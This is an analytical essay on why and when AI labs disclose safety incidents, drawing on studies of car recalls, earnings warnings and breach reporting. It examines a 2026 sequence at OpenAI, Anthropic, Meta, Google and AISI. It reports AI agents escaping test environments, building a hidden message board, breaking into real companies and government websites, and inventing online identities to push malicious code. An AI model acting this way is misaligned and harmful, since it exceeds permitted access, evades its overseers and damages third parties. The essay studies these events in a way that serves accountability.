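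Time also affects carmakers and AI labs differently. A defective car continues to injure people, so complaints accumulate and delay hurts the carmaker more, until it recalls the car even if it has to go first. A break-in during a lab's test may do no further harm once the test is over, and may become harder to trace as records disappear. The lab could then wait indefinitely for a rival to disclose first, and might not follow even if one did. Labs may find it especially easy to postpone disclosing incidents that have hurt nobody. A study of toy recalls described in strategy+business found that companies took longer over preventive recalls than over those that followed reports of harm, perhaps because investors often saw a preventive recall as an admission of guilt.

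The largest difference between car recalls and AI incidents is probably how easily outsiders can detect the problem. Millions of drivers can notice failing brakes and complain to a regulator, so a carmaker that delays disclosure risks being found out. When something goes wrong in an internal AI test, the lab may be the only party with any evidence of it.

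## What company financial reporting shows

In October 2003 the American telephone company Qwest announced that it would restate its results for 2000 and 2001. A few days later its rival AT&T announced that it had understated its expenses for 2001 and 2002. *Herd behavior in voluntary disclosure decisions*, a 2005 dissertation, mentions the two announcements as one of several signs that companies disclose around the same time as each other, much as carmakers do.

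Financial reporting has an advantage over recalls as evidence because the law often requires one group of companies to disclose and leaves similar companies free to choose. Researchers can then see how the first group's disclosures affect the companies that have a choice. Some studies find that those companies disclose more, while other studies find that they disclose less.

### Warnings and forecasts that spread

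An earnings warning is a company's notice that its profits will be lower than investors expect. The shortfall may be the manager's fault, or the whole industry may be doing badly. Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, proposed that managers try to warn soon after their peers to look less responsible for the shortfall. They used duration analysis, which estimates how the chance of a warning changes as time passes and other companies warn. They found that companies brought their warnings forward after their peers warned.

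Tse and Tucker concluded that the clusters were mainly due to herding, after testing whether a downturn had hurt all these companies at once or managers had learned about their own prospects from a peer's warning. *Peer performance and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings recognition* also finds that managers disclose bad news promptly when their peers do poorly, but attributes this to investors' demands rather than herding. In either case, the pressure comes from the audience. But a company with poor profits has to report them at the end of the quarter anyway, so a peer's warning changes only the timing of the disclosure.

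Forecasts are better evidence on whether companies disclose at all, because a company can choose never to publish one. The 2005 dissertation followed 1,981 companies over the eight quarters to September 2001 and recorded when they forecast their capital spending (on factories and equipment, for example). Such forecasts reveal a company's plans to its competitors. The tendency to follow peers was stronger in competitive industries, when earlier forecasts were precise or announced cuts, and among managers with weaker reputations.

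One explanation is that managers learn from each other's decisions. Suppose every manager has an equally reliable hunch about whether disclosing will benefit their company. If the first two disclose because their hunches are favourable, a third with an unfavourable hunch should disclose anyway, since two hunches outweigh one. A fourth should do the same, so a whole industry could disclose because of two managers' hunches. If those two hunches were unfavourable, the whole industry could stay silent. With only a handful of leading AI labs, the first one or two decisions could matter a great deal.

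The dissertation's result held when adjusted for lasting differences between industries and, in a separate check, for differences between quarters. Neither adjustment would account for a slump that hit one industry in one quarter, which matters because American business investment was falling in 2001.

*Institutional ownership, peer pressure and voluntary disclosures* (Lin, Mao and Wang, 2017) uses the cutoff between two stock indexes to separate peer pressure from shared circumstances. The Russell 1000 covers roughly the 1,000 largest listed American companies, and the Russell 2000 covers the next 2,000. Funds that track an index put more money into its larger members. The company ranked 1,001st is one of the largest in its index, so it attracts much more institutional money than the nearly identical company ranked 1,000th, which is one of the smallest in its index. The extra institutional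 ownership also improves the information available about the company.

Industry peers of the companies just inside the Russell 2000 became more likely to issue forecasts, and issued them more often. Lin and colleagues suggest that these peers were competing for capital. A company's exact rank near the cut-off is largely luck, so an industry downturn is unlikely to explain the result. But the cut-off affects what a company discloses only indirectly, by changing who owns it. Investors may therefore have asked for more information across the industry, without any company responding to another's disclosures.

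*Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions* (Seo, 2021) looked at disclosures more directly, including management forecasts, press releases and the filings in which American companies report important events between their regular reports. Disclosures by industry peers led companies to disclose more. The effect was stronger for companies that depended more on outside finance, which Seo interprets as a sign that a peer's disclosure makes silence more damaging to a company's reputation with investors. AI labs raise large sums from investors, so they should be especially exposed to this pressure.

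### German firms that said less

*When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) found the opposite effect in Germany. German law requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, because creditors have only restricted claims against the owners, but it exempts firms with unlimited liability. For years hardly anyone enforced the rule, and only 5% to 10% of the companies it covered complied. A reform in 2007 introduced escalating fines and a free online register. Compliance rose above 90%, and the public could read the accounts of more than 900,000 companies for the first time.

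The researchers examined the files of Creditreform, Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, which sells assessments of how likely businesses are to pay their debts. After the reform, the bureau was 68% more likely to have a limited-liability company's accounts, but 43% less likely to have an unlimited-liability firm's. The unlimited-liability firms, which the reform did not regulate, made up 56% of the database, so by a rough calculation the loss of their accounts offset about three-fifths of the gain.

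The timing fits a response to the newly published accounts. The reform first applied to accounts for 2006, which weren't published until late 2007. The bureau's supply of unregulated firms' accounts barely changed for 2006 and fell noticeably afterwards. The 2009 recession doesn't match this pattern because it was brief and came later.

Breuer and colleagues explain the fall as free-riding. A bank that can read the accounts of ten bakeries in a town can estimate fairly well how an eleventh is doing, so the eleventh can keep its accounts from competitors and still get credit. The other ten might respond by publishing less if the law allowed it. Creditreform used published accounts to estimate the assets, sales and staff numbers of other firms in the same industry.

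These results might only reflect the bureau no longer asking unregulated firms for their accounts, so the researchers also studied what companies actually published, using a second gap in the law. At the time, a limited-liability company counted as medium-sized if it exceeded two of three limits two years in a row: assets of €4.84 million, sales of €9.68 million and 50 employees. It then had to publish audited accounts with an income statement and a management report. A small company had to publish only a condensed, unaudited balance sheet with short notes.

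To estimate what companies would publish by choice, the researchers looked at much larger companies, with assets of about €66 million, which tend to exceed the legal minimum. These published about 19,000 characters each and received about 52 clicks on the official website, or 365 characters per click. At that rate, a company with 22 clicks would publish about 8,000 characters. Medium-sized companies just above the limits published 65% more than this benchmark, and small companies just below them published 35% less, a shortfall of slightly more than a page. A 10% rise in disclosure by regulated companies therefore corresponded to a fall of about 5% among the others.

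The standard is questionable because readers may want different things from large and small companies' accounts. But the gap between small and medium-sized companies was also wider in industries whose members grew and shrank together, and in local industries with more medium-sized companies. Free-riding would produce both patterns, and neither comparison relies on the standard. Companies that dislike publicity also have a reason to stay below the size limits, which could explain part of the gap.

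When one company stops disclosing, that also seems to prompt others to start. Breuer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Baginski and Hinson, which found that companies began to publish forecasts after their peers had stopped.

### Vaguer reports and copied misconduct

A company can also respond to its peers' disclosures by disclosing less precisely. In 2019 China opened a new stock market section, the STAR board, and required companies listing there to publish details of their innovations and industry. *Peer effects of corporate disclosures* (Liu, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that when these companies disclosed more, others in their industries issued less precise earnings forecasts, such as wider ranges. The effect was stronger for companies under more competitive pressure. Liu and colleagues think managers became less certain of future profits and therefore more cautious.

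This differs from free-riding because the managers still issued forecasts, so counting disclosures would not reveal the change. A lab might similarly follow a rival's detailed incident report with a brief notice that outsiders could hardly check.

When one company admits to misreporting, others may start doing the same. *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* examines 2,376 announcements between 1997 and 2008 in which companies corrected their earlier accounts. Afterwards, other companies in the same industry or neighbourhood were more likely to begin manipulating their own earnings, often in the same part of the accounts. This did not happen if regulators or shareholders had taken action against the first company. Harsh treatment of the first AI lab to disclose could therefore discourage other labs from being careless, but also from disclosing their own incidents. However, labs have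 less to gain by imitating a break-in than companies have by inflating their profits.

### How enforcement can make silence safer

Crowding out can happen even if companies reveal nothing about each other. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, modeled a law that requires disclosure only from companies with bad news. As in Dye's model, some managers have no information. A company that hides bad news may get caught, in which case it loses the undeserved part of its share price and pays a penalty of ρ times that amount. It therefore does better by hiding the news only if the probability that it gets caught is below

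1/(1 + ρ)

If the penalty equals the undeserved gain (ρ = 1), the company hides the news when its probability of being caught is less than half. In the model, the authorities are more likely to catch companies with worse news. Companies with the worst news therefore obey the law and disclose it, those with the best news disclose voluntarily, and those in the middle stay silent, some of them illegally.

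Stricter enforcement leaves fewer companies with bad news in the silent group. Investors then view silence more favorably, so companies with fairly good news have less reason to set themselves apart by disclosing it.

The earlier incident example works the same way. In that example, 34% of labs had had an incident, the value of silence was 0.82, and labs disclosed the mildest 18% of incidents. Suppose a law requires a lab to disclose any incident that leaves it worth less than 0.5. If nobody enforces the law, nothing changes. If every lab obeys it, the silent group contains only labs without incidents and labs with milder ones, so the value of silence rises to 0.95. Voluntary disclosure then falls from the mildest 18% of incidents to the mildest 5%, although total disclosure rises from 18% to 55%.

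Franke and Simons conclude that crowding out can reduce overall transparency, although share prices become more accurate on average. They also find that better detection increases compliance more effectively than larger penalties. A larger penalty matters only if a company is caught, whereas better detection also makes the company more likely to lose its inflated share price.

### Whether another report is still needed

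The effect of a peer's disclosure depends on what the audience wants to know. If ten of eleven bakeries publish their accounts, a bank can largely infer how the eleventh is trading, so that bakery can stay silent without arousing much suspicion. An investor who wants to know whether a particular manager has hidden a problem learns much less from another manager's admission, and may start to wonder why the first manager has said nothing.

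The pressure to disclose also depends on what others disclose. When Creditreform estimated a silent firm's figures from those of similar firms, silence did the firm little harm as long as the others were doing reasonably well. If customers judged a silent lab the same way after two rivals had reported break-ins, they would assume it had had one too.

Incident reports should therefore usually make a rival's silence look worse. A customer deciding whether to trust a lab with its data wants to know what that lab's models have done, which it can't establish from another lab's report. A company whose servers a model has broken into needs to hear from the lab responsible.

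Once one lab has explained how a model escaped through a flaw in a test machine, however, other labs and safety researchers learn less from another report of the same flaw, though it would still help them judge how common the flaw is. A lab could sincerely believe that its own report is unnecessary because the lesson is already public. It would be most tempted to think so if its incident was minor and had no outside victim.

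Most of the studies in which disclosure spread were of listed companies that compete for investors. The German firms that stopped disclosing were mostly small and privately owned. The leading AI labs have more in common with the listed companies, but smaller developers that fall below the size limits in AI laws may behave more like the German firms.

### Data breaches

A data breach resembles an AI incident more than a forecast does, because the company may be the only party that knows about it and admitting it can lead to lawsuits. American listed companies have faced this problem for years under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what they tell investors.

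Warnings about cyber attacks in the risk section of companies' annual reports once helped predict which companies would later suffer a breach. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, which found that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk in 2011. Companies had begun to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. A general warning takes almost no effort to write, and it helps protect a company from the complaint that it hid the risk. Disclosure can therefore spread to nearly every company while becoming less informative.

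Some companies also described an incident as a possibility after it had happened. The SEC settled charges of this kind with the education company Pearson, with Altaba, formerly Yahoo, which paid $35 million over a data breach, and with Facebook, which paid $100 million over the misuse of its users' data. These cases show that some companies concealed incidents, but not how many did, because they include only companies that the SEC caught.

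In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to report a cyber attack publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company makes that decision itself, and the SEC has said it does not second-guess such judgements if they are made in good faith. As with car recalls, much of the company's freedom to delay comes before the four days begin.

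The law can also make a partial admission riskier than silence. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under an important part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. The SEC can still take action over such an omission. But investors can sue over a misleading half-truth, such as an incomplete account of an attack. A listed AI lab might therefore say nothing until it was sure of the facts, and legal caution could make that delay long.

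### AI incidents in company filings

*Whose Risks Count?* also tested whether AI disclosures spread from one company to another. The researchers sorted incidents and the warnings in companies' filings into 24 types of risk. For each of the 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

In half the cases, the company did not disclose the relevant risk before or after the incident. In 45% it had disclosed the risk beforehand, and in only 5% it first disclosed the risk afterwards. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise a warning to name the technology, product or harm involved. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts, and Meta then revised its warning about such attacks only in general terms.

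Most of the growth in companies' AI risk disclosures came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If companies had copied the first to disclose a risk, the warnings should have spread gradually from earlier years. Tesla disclosed two types of AI risk in early 2016, and Microsoft disclosed five others in 2018. By the end of 2022, no type appeared in the filings of more than 10% of the companies, and none of Microsoft's five appeared in more than 5%. Only 13% of companies disclosed any AI harm at that point, but the share had reached 46% two years later and stood at 57% by the third quarter of 2026.

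The researchers counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94% of them in 2023 or later. They conclude that companies were responding to a common shock, the arrival of ChatGPT, rather than to the companies that had disclosed first. This is persuasive for the years before 2023, when hardly any companies followed Tesla or Microsoft, but less so for the surge that began that year. The busiest quarter, with 27% of the occasions, was the first of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. By then companies had had time to read each other's 2023 filings, so some may have copied their peers.

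Companies' own incidents seem to have had little effect on the new warnings. Only 6% of the warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Almost all (98%) followed one of the same type at another company in that time, but such incidents were so common that the figure doesn't show whether companies learned from them.

Companies were much more likely to disclose a risk if the harm could cost them money. They disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Scams fell in between. Companies often left them out at first, perhaps because the victims bore the losses, but were more likely to add scams after an incident than to add most other risks.

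Company size may also matter. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, many of which involved its driver-assistance features. Amazon had done so before only 8 of 150. The researchers suggest that one AI failure may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size. If so, securities law would put more pressure on a listed company that sells little except AI than on Alphabet, because the same incident at Google DeepMind would be less likely to matter to investors in what is mostly an advertising business.

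## The AI lab disclosures of July to October 2026

Research on recalls and company accounts draws on thousands of decisions. AI labs have made far fewer decisions about disclosure, most of them in the about twelve weeks between 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, and 9 October, when Anthropic published a report. But for several of these disclosures, the public knows when the lab found the incident as well as when it disclosed it. Researchers who study car recalls have mostly lacked the date of discovery.

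### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by a system of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The system reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, and nobody was directing it.

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not know this yet. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents inside its network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly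 on 21 July.

These details strengthen the case that the disclosure was prompted. OpenAI's own alert exposed the activity, but by then Hugging Face had a clue pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long.

The disclosure came ten days after the first break-in and two days after the alert, but some staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked out a server. OpenAI gave a full account of these events on 26 August, in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That was 92 days after the agents first got onto the internet against the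 rules.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that the agents had built a message board or understand what it meant. A large company can hold evidence of an incident for weeks before it reaches anyone who could decide to publish it, whereas models of disclosure treat a firm as either knowing about an incident or not.

OpenAI had also made a smaller disclosure on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company said it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. No outsider is known to have forced this disclosure, the first by a lab that summer, so it may have been voluntary.

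### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began reading its test records on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found its three incidents by Friday. In the most serious, Claude broke into a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and took login details and several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, an unreleased model got into another company's systems and stopped once it identified the target as real.

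The public learned of these incidents on 30 July, six days after Anthropic did and at least 91 days after the earliest break-ins in April. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents.

In its post, Anthropic twice encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews, and commended OpenAI for publishing its report. The advice was good, and it also suited Anthropic, since its own incidents would look less unusual if other labs found some too. The post also named Irregular, the security contractor whose test machines had a live internet connection. This gave journalists, and other labs that used Irregular, a specific reason to check.

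### The UK AI Security Institute and Meta

The next disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. On 4 August, its *Incident Report* (2026) described 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations. They occurred in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

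AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and told the public a week later. At least two outsiders were already suspicious of the code, but neither seems to have traced it to AISI, so the disclosure counts as voluntary. AISI sells no models, so disclosure was less risky for it than for a lab. Its report also revealed what two companies' models had done, which neither company could have kept private.

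On 5 August The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that a Meta model had broken into another company during a test and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the break-in to other news organisations. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) quotes a Meta statement attributing the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Information's report prompted the disclosure, although many headlines that week presented it as Meta's own announcement. Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a United States senator, was still asking Meta when it had detected the break-in and when it had told the victim, so nobody outside could calculate the delay between the two.

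### Google

In May, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. Google learned of this at the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google's head of security engineering said Gemini had treated the three websites as within the scope of its test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

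This disclosure was prompted too. It came between 110 and 140 days after the events, depending on when in May they happened, and about seven weeks after Google learned of them.

### Government websites

A week later, on 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public website for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said that the agent had not accessed personal information. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, 98 days before the announcement. Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by telephone before making the announcement, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the break-in. The public learned of it from the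 harmed party, and OpenAI only confirmed that its models had done something it did not intend.

The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and the company found no evidence of a break-in. That day Transluce, the research group that had earlier traced agent activity back to March, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

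It is unclear whether OpenAI's statement about the US websites was voluntary. The company was already conducting what Altman called an extensive review of how its agents had used the internet. But Australia had gone public the day before, and Transluce had just published or was about to.

On 28 September, Transluce reported two more failed attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada. The first took place on 28 May, 123 days before the report, and the second on 9 June. Transluce was not confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible, though the tactics used resembled those of agents it had linked to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

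Transluce's discoveries weaken the assumption that an AI incident is unlikely to come to light if the lab hides it. A lab's internal tests are hard to observe from outside, but an agent that reaches the internet can leave traces on other people's servers, where an outsider may find them months later.

Anthropic's report of 9 October described a milder incident. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The report also mentioned a model that submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped short of submitting them. No one outside Anthropic is known to have asked about either incident, so the disclosure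 appears to have been voluntary.

### How long the disclosures took

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation responsible found it | When it became public | Days from event to publication | Days from discovery to publication | Type of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 | 2 | Prompted |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | At least 91 | 6 | Voluntary |
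| AISI, software project and others | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 | 7 | Voluntary |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown | Unknown | Prompted |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | 18 September | 110–140 | About 50 | Prompted |
| OpenAI, Australian health statistics | 18 June | Unknown | 24 September | 98 | Unknown | Made public by the government |
| OpenAI, US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
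| Possibly OpenAI, Canadian archives | 28 May and 9 June | Unknown | 28 September | 123 and 111 | Unknown | Made public by Transluce |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unknown | 9 October | 83 | Unknown | Apparently voluntary |

The time from event to publication is a poor measure of a lab's candour. Anthropic and Google both took more than three months to publish, but Anthropic had known about its incidents for only six days, and Google for about seven weeks. The last two columns are more informative. Anthropic made both of the company disclosures that look voluntary, while journalists, governments and researchers brought about most of the others.

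A lab that is prompted to disclose can also reveal more than anyone asked about. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used login details exposed on the internet to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. Hugging Face had no obvious way of knowing about the accounts accessed in the other tests.

### Labs that reported nothing

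Ortutay's timeline lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but none at xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese lab. It is a journalist's selection of notable events, so a company missing from it could still have disclosed an incident. When Google confirmed its break-ins, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described the company as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse, which implies that at least one other lab had not disclosed one either.

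A lab that has not publicly disclosed an incident may have had none, or may never have searched its records for one. It may also have found one and told only the victim or a regulator, or nobody. Most of these incidents came from tests in which a model with its usual safeguards switched off tries to break into computers, and some labs may not run such tests.

Silence alone can be weak evidence that a lab has had no incident. Suppose, hypothetically, that people think there is a 50% chance that a lab has had an incident. If it has, there is a 50% chance that the lab looks for and finds the incident, and if it does, a 50% chance that it tells the public. A lab with an incident would then stay silent 75% of the time, and a lab without one would always stay silent. After hearing nothing, people should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 43%. Silence would be stronger evidence if the lab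 were known to have searched for incidents and to publish what it finds.

Knowing which contractors a lab uses would be more informative. In August, a lab that used Irregular and had disclosed nothing deserved more suspicion, at least about that flaw, than a lab that ran all its tests on its own machines.

### A reason to search

OpenAI's disclosure certainly influenced Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) repeats that the disclosure prompted the company's July investigation. Most of the theory describes a slightly different kind of influence. In Dye's model and those that followed, chance determines whether a manager has information, whereas Anthropic already had the information in its files and needed a reason to look.

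A lab decides separately whether to search for incidents. Suppose it loses 10 if an outsider exposes an incident it never looked for, 4 if it finds and reports the incident itself, and 0.5 by searching. In the earlier example of a shared flaw, the chance that a lab had had an incident was 0.34 before a rival's disclosure and 0.74 after it. Suppose also that an outsider would expose an incident with probability 0.2.

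Before the rival's disclosure, the lab's expected loss is 0.34 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.68, if it does not search, and 0.34 × 4 + 0.5, or 1.86, if it searches and reports, so it does not search. Suppose the disclosure raises the chance that the lab has had an incident from 0.34 to 0.74, and also sends journalists looking for similar incidents, which raises the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected loss is then 4.44 without a search and 3.46 with one, so the lab searches. If the chance of exposure had stayed at 0.2, the expected loss without a search would have been only 1.48, and the lab still would not have searched.

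This example leaves out an important reason to search, which is to stop the break-ins. Anthropic halted its tests on the first day of its review and found the open connection soon afterwards. The example also assumes the lab will report whatever it finds. A lab that expected to hide a bad result might still search so it could fix the flaw, or avoid searching so it could truthfully say it knew of nothing.

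OpenAI's disclosure explains why Anthropic looked, but it does not fully explain why Anthropic published. The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, but by 27 July it had told Irregular and begun to contact the victims. Irregular had other customers with the same problem, so the incidents would probably have been hard to keep secret for long. Anthropic may have published mainly because it values openness or because it expected the story to come out anyway, and the dates fit both explanations.

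### One contractor, three labs

Anthropic, Meta and Google all had their incidents during tests by the contractor Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no sophisticated attack, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's incident involved the same issue, according to The Straits Times. The incidents therefore had a common cause, and would have happened even if no lab had disclosed anything.

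Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, attributed OpenAI's incident to the same contractor. But OpenAI described an internal test on its own systems, and its models got out through a flaw in the software meant to contain them. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The incidents at the five organisations therefore had three different immediate causes, but all five organisations were testing how well capable models could attack computers, with some of the usual safeguards off.

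Three labs had similar incidents because they shared a contractor, but this does not explain the timing of the disclosures. The first break-ins in Irregular's tests happened in April and more followed in May, but none became public until OpenAI disclosed an incident with a different cause. Without the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July, and the faulty connection could have stayed open longer.

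Irregular probably also passed the news from one lab to another. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Google learned of its own incident within days. If Irregular checked its other customers' tests and told them what it found, at least three labs had much the same technical information by early August. That is close to the test of pressure suggested earlier, in which rivals learn privately of a flaw and observers see which of them disclose it publicly.

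Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents, Meta's incident became public through a leak, and Google said nothing for about seven weeks. Learning of the flaw was not enough to make every lab disclose. Meta deserves some benefit of the doubt, because if it too learned of its incident at the end of July, it had known for only about a week when the leak came. AISI, which nobody accuses of hiding anything, took as long to publish.

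### Why Google could wait

Google knew about its incident but kept quiet while Anthropic, AISI and Meta went public within a week of one another. This is the clearest stall in the sequence. On 6 August Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and joked that Google needed to catch up.

The model of suspicion does not easily explain Google's silence. In the shared-flaw example, two disclosures raised the audience's belief that another lab had had an incident to 0.88. If all the remaining labs then kept quiet, an audience that reasoned perfectly would value each of them at 0.56. A lab with a trivial incident could prove it was worth nearly 1 by disclosing, so it would disclose unless that cost it more than 0.44, almost half its value. Google's incident was not trivial, but it does not look worse than Anthropic's, and because Google earns most of its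 money from advertising, disclosure was unlikely to cost it anywhere near half its value.

Google may have judged correctly that its audience was less suspicious than the model's. Receivers in the experiments also thought too well of senders who stayed silent. People could joke about Google's absence without concluding that it was hiding something, and a customer who did suspect Google had no obvious way to confirm the suspicion.

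Another possibility is that Google thought its report would add nothing, because Anthropic had already described the flaw and Irregular had said in early August that it had no open issues. If so, Google acted like the German firms that published less once similar firms' accounts were available. The argument is reasonable for engineering lessons, but it does not help a customer who wants to know what Gemini has done.

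Google also had less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to convince investors that its AI models were under control. It may have believed that the law did not require a public report, though customers might have wanted one anyway.

The most serious incident was reported first, which is further evidence against a simple cascade. If pressure had been building, labs should have reported mild incidents first and more serious ones later. The first report concerned OpenAI's agents taking control of important parts of Hugging Face's systems, while the last concerned a false tip in a spam folder. Victims are more likely to notice a serious intrusion, so the incident that was hardest to hide came out first. The milder ones emerged as labs searched their records and outsiders looked for traces.

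The revelations resumed in September, when news about Google, Australia, the US websites and Canada came out within eleven days. Most of it came from a newspaper, a government and a research group, and nothing suggests that one lab's admission led to the next. The greater risk of discovery explains this period better than suspicion of silent labs does. Nobody can calculate that risk, because nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden, but a lab had much less reason in October than in June to be confident of keeping one secret.

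### How people reacted

OpenAI's disclosure earned it some goodwill from Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive security work. But calls for a fuller account continued, and by 29 July security researchers as well as executives were making them, according to Fortune (2026). A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all documents that might be relevant to the break-in, a request that often comes before an investigation or a lawsuit. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first disclosure, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day.

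Meta faced political scrutiny even though it was not the first company to disclose. In its statement, it compared the break-in to incidents that other companies had already reported, much as managers do when they issue profit warnings soon after their peers. Blunt Rochester, however, called the similarity an alarming pattern. In her letter, she thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings and asked it 18 sets of questions. She requested complete transcripts of the test runs and asked whether Meta's models had ever done anything similar before and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. She also called for federal rules on testing and disclosure.

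Some of the political consequences affected labs that had disclosed nothing. In early August, while Google's incident was still private, the White House invited Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to discuss a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks. A lab that stays silent avoids hostile letters about its own incident, but it may still be subject to rules that result from its rivals' incidents.

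By September the criticism was as much about delay as about the incidents. Albanese objected to how long OpenAI had taken. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of keeping the break-ins quiet for months, which was somewhat unfair, since Google had known for about seven weeks. Labs with old incidents could now expect people to ask when they had found out, which makes a late admission more embarrassing. A lab that expects to be caught therefore has more reason to disclose at once, but one that has already waited for months may decide to keep waiting.

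At least one article about Anthropic's disclosure was more neutral. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) mentioned that Anthropic had found the incidents in its own review and that two of the victims had been unaware of them. It also quoted a security executive who expected more such incidents. One article is not enough to show that reporters reward candour, especially since Anthropic's incidents were less serious than OpenAI's.

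Investors' reactions are harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning to list their shares when Meta's incident became public, as Shepparton News noted, so neither had a public share price that could fall. Meta and Google's parent company were publicly traded, but both depend mainly on advertising, so a drop as small as the 0.89% that followed leading car recalls would be almost impossible to attribute to a single AI test. Customers had little immediate reason to leave OpenAI, which said the attack had not affected their data or the products they used. Some may have left anyway, or privately asked for stronger guarantees.

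The labs' largest known setbacks were self-imposed. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack and delayed some of its most advanced training. In September, a day after its statement on the US websites, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. These setbacks came from the incidents and the need to prevent more of them, so they were not strictly due to disclosure. But disclosing a dangerous fault makes it hard for a lab to carry on as before, so a lab that hides one and keeps training may overtake it.

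### Admissions as advertising

Willison's joke works because a model that can break into a company is, from one point of view, an impressive product. A lab that admits to such an incident also tells customers, investors and governments that its models are powerful. The disclosure is a form of advertising if that message helps the lab more than the embarrassment hurts it.

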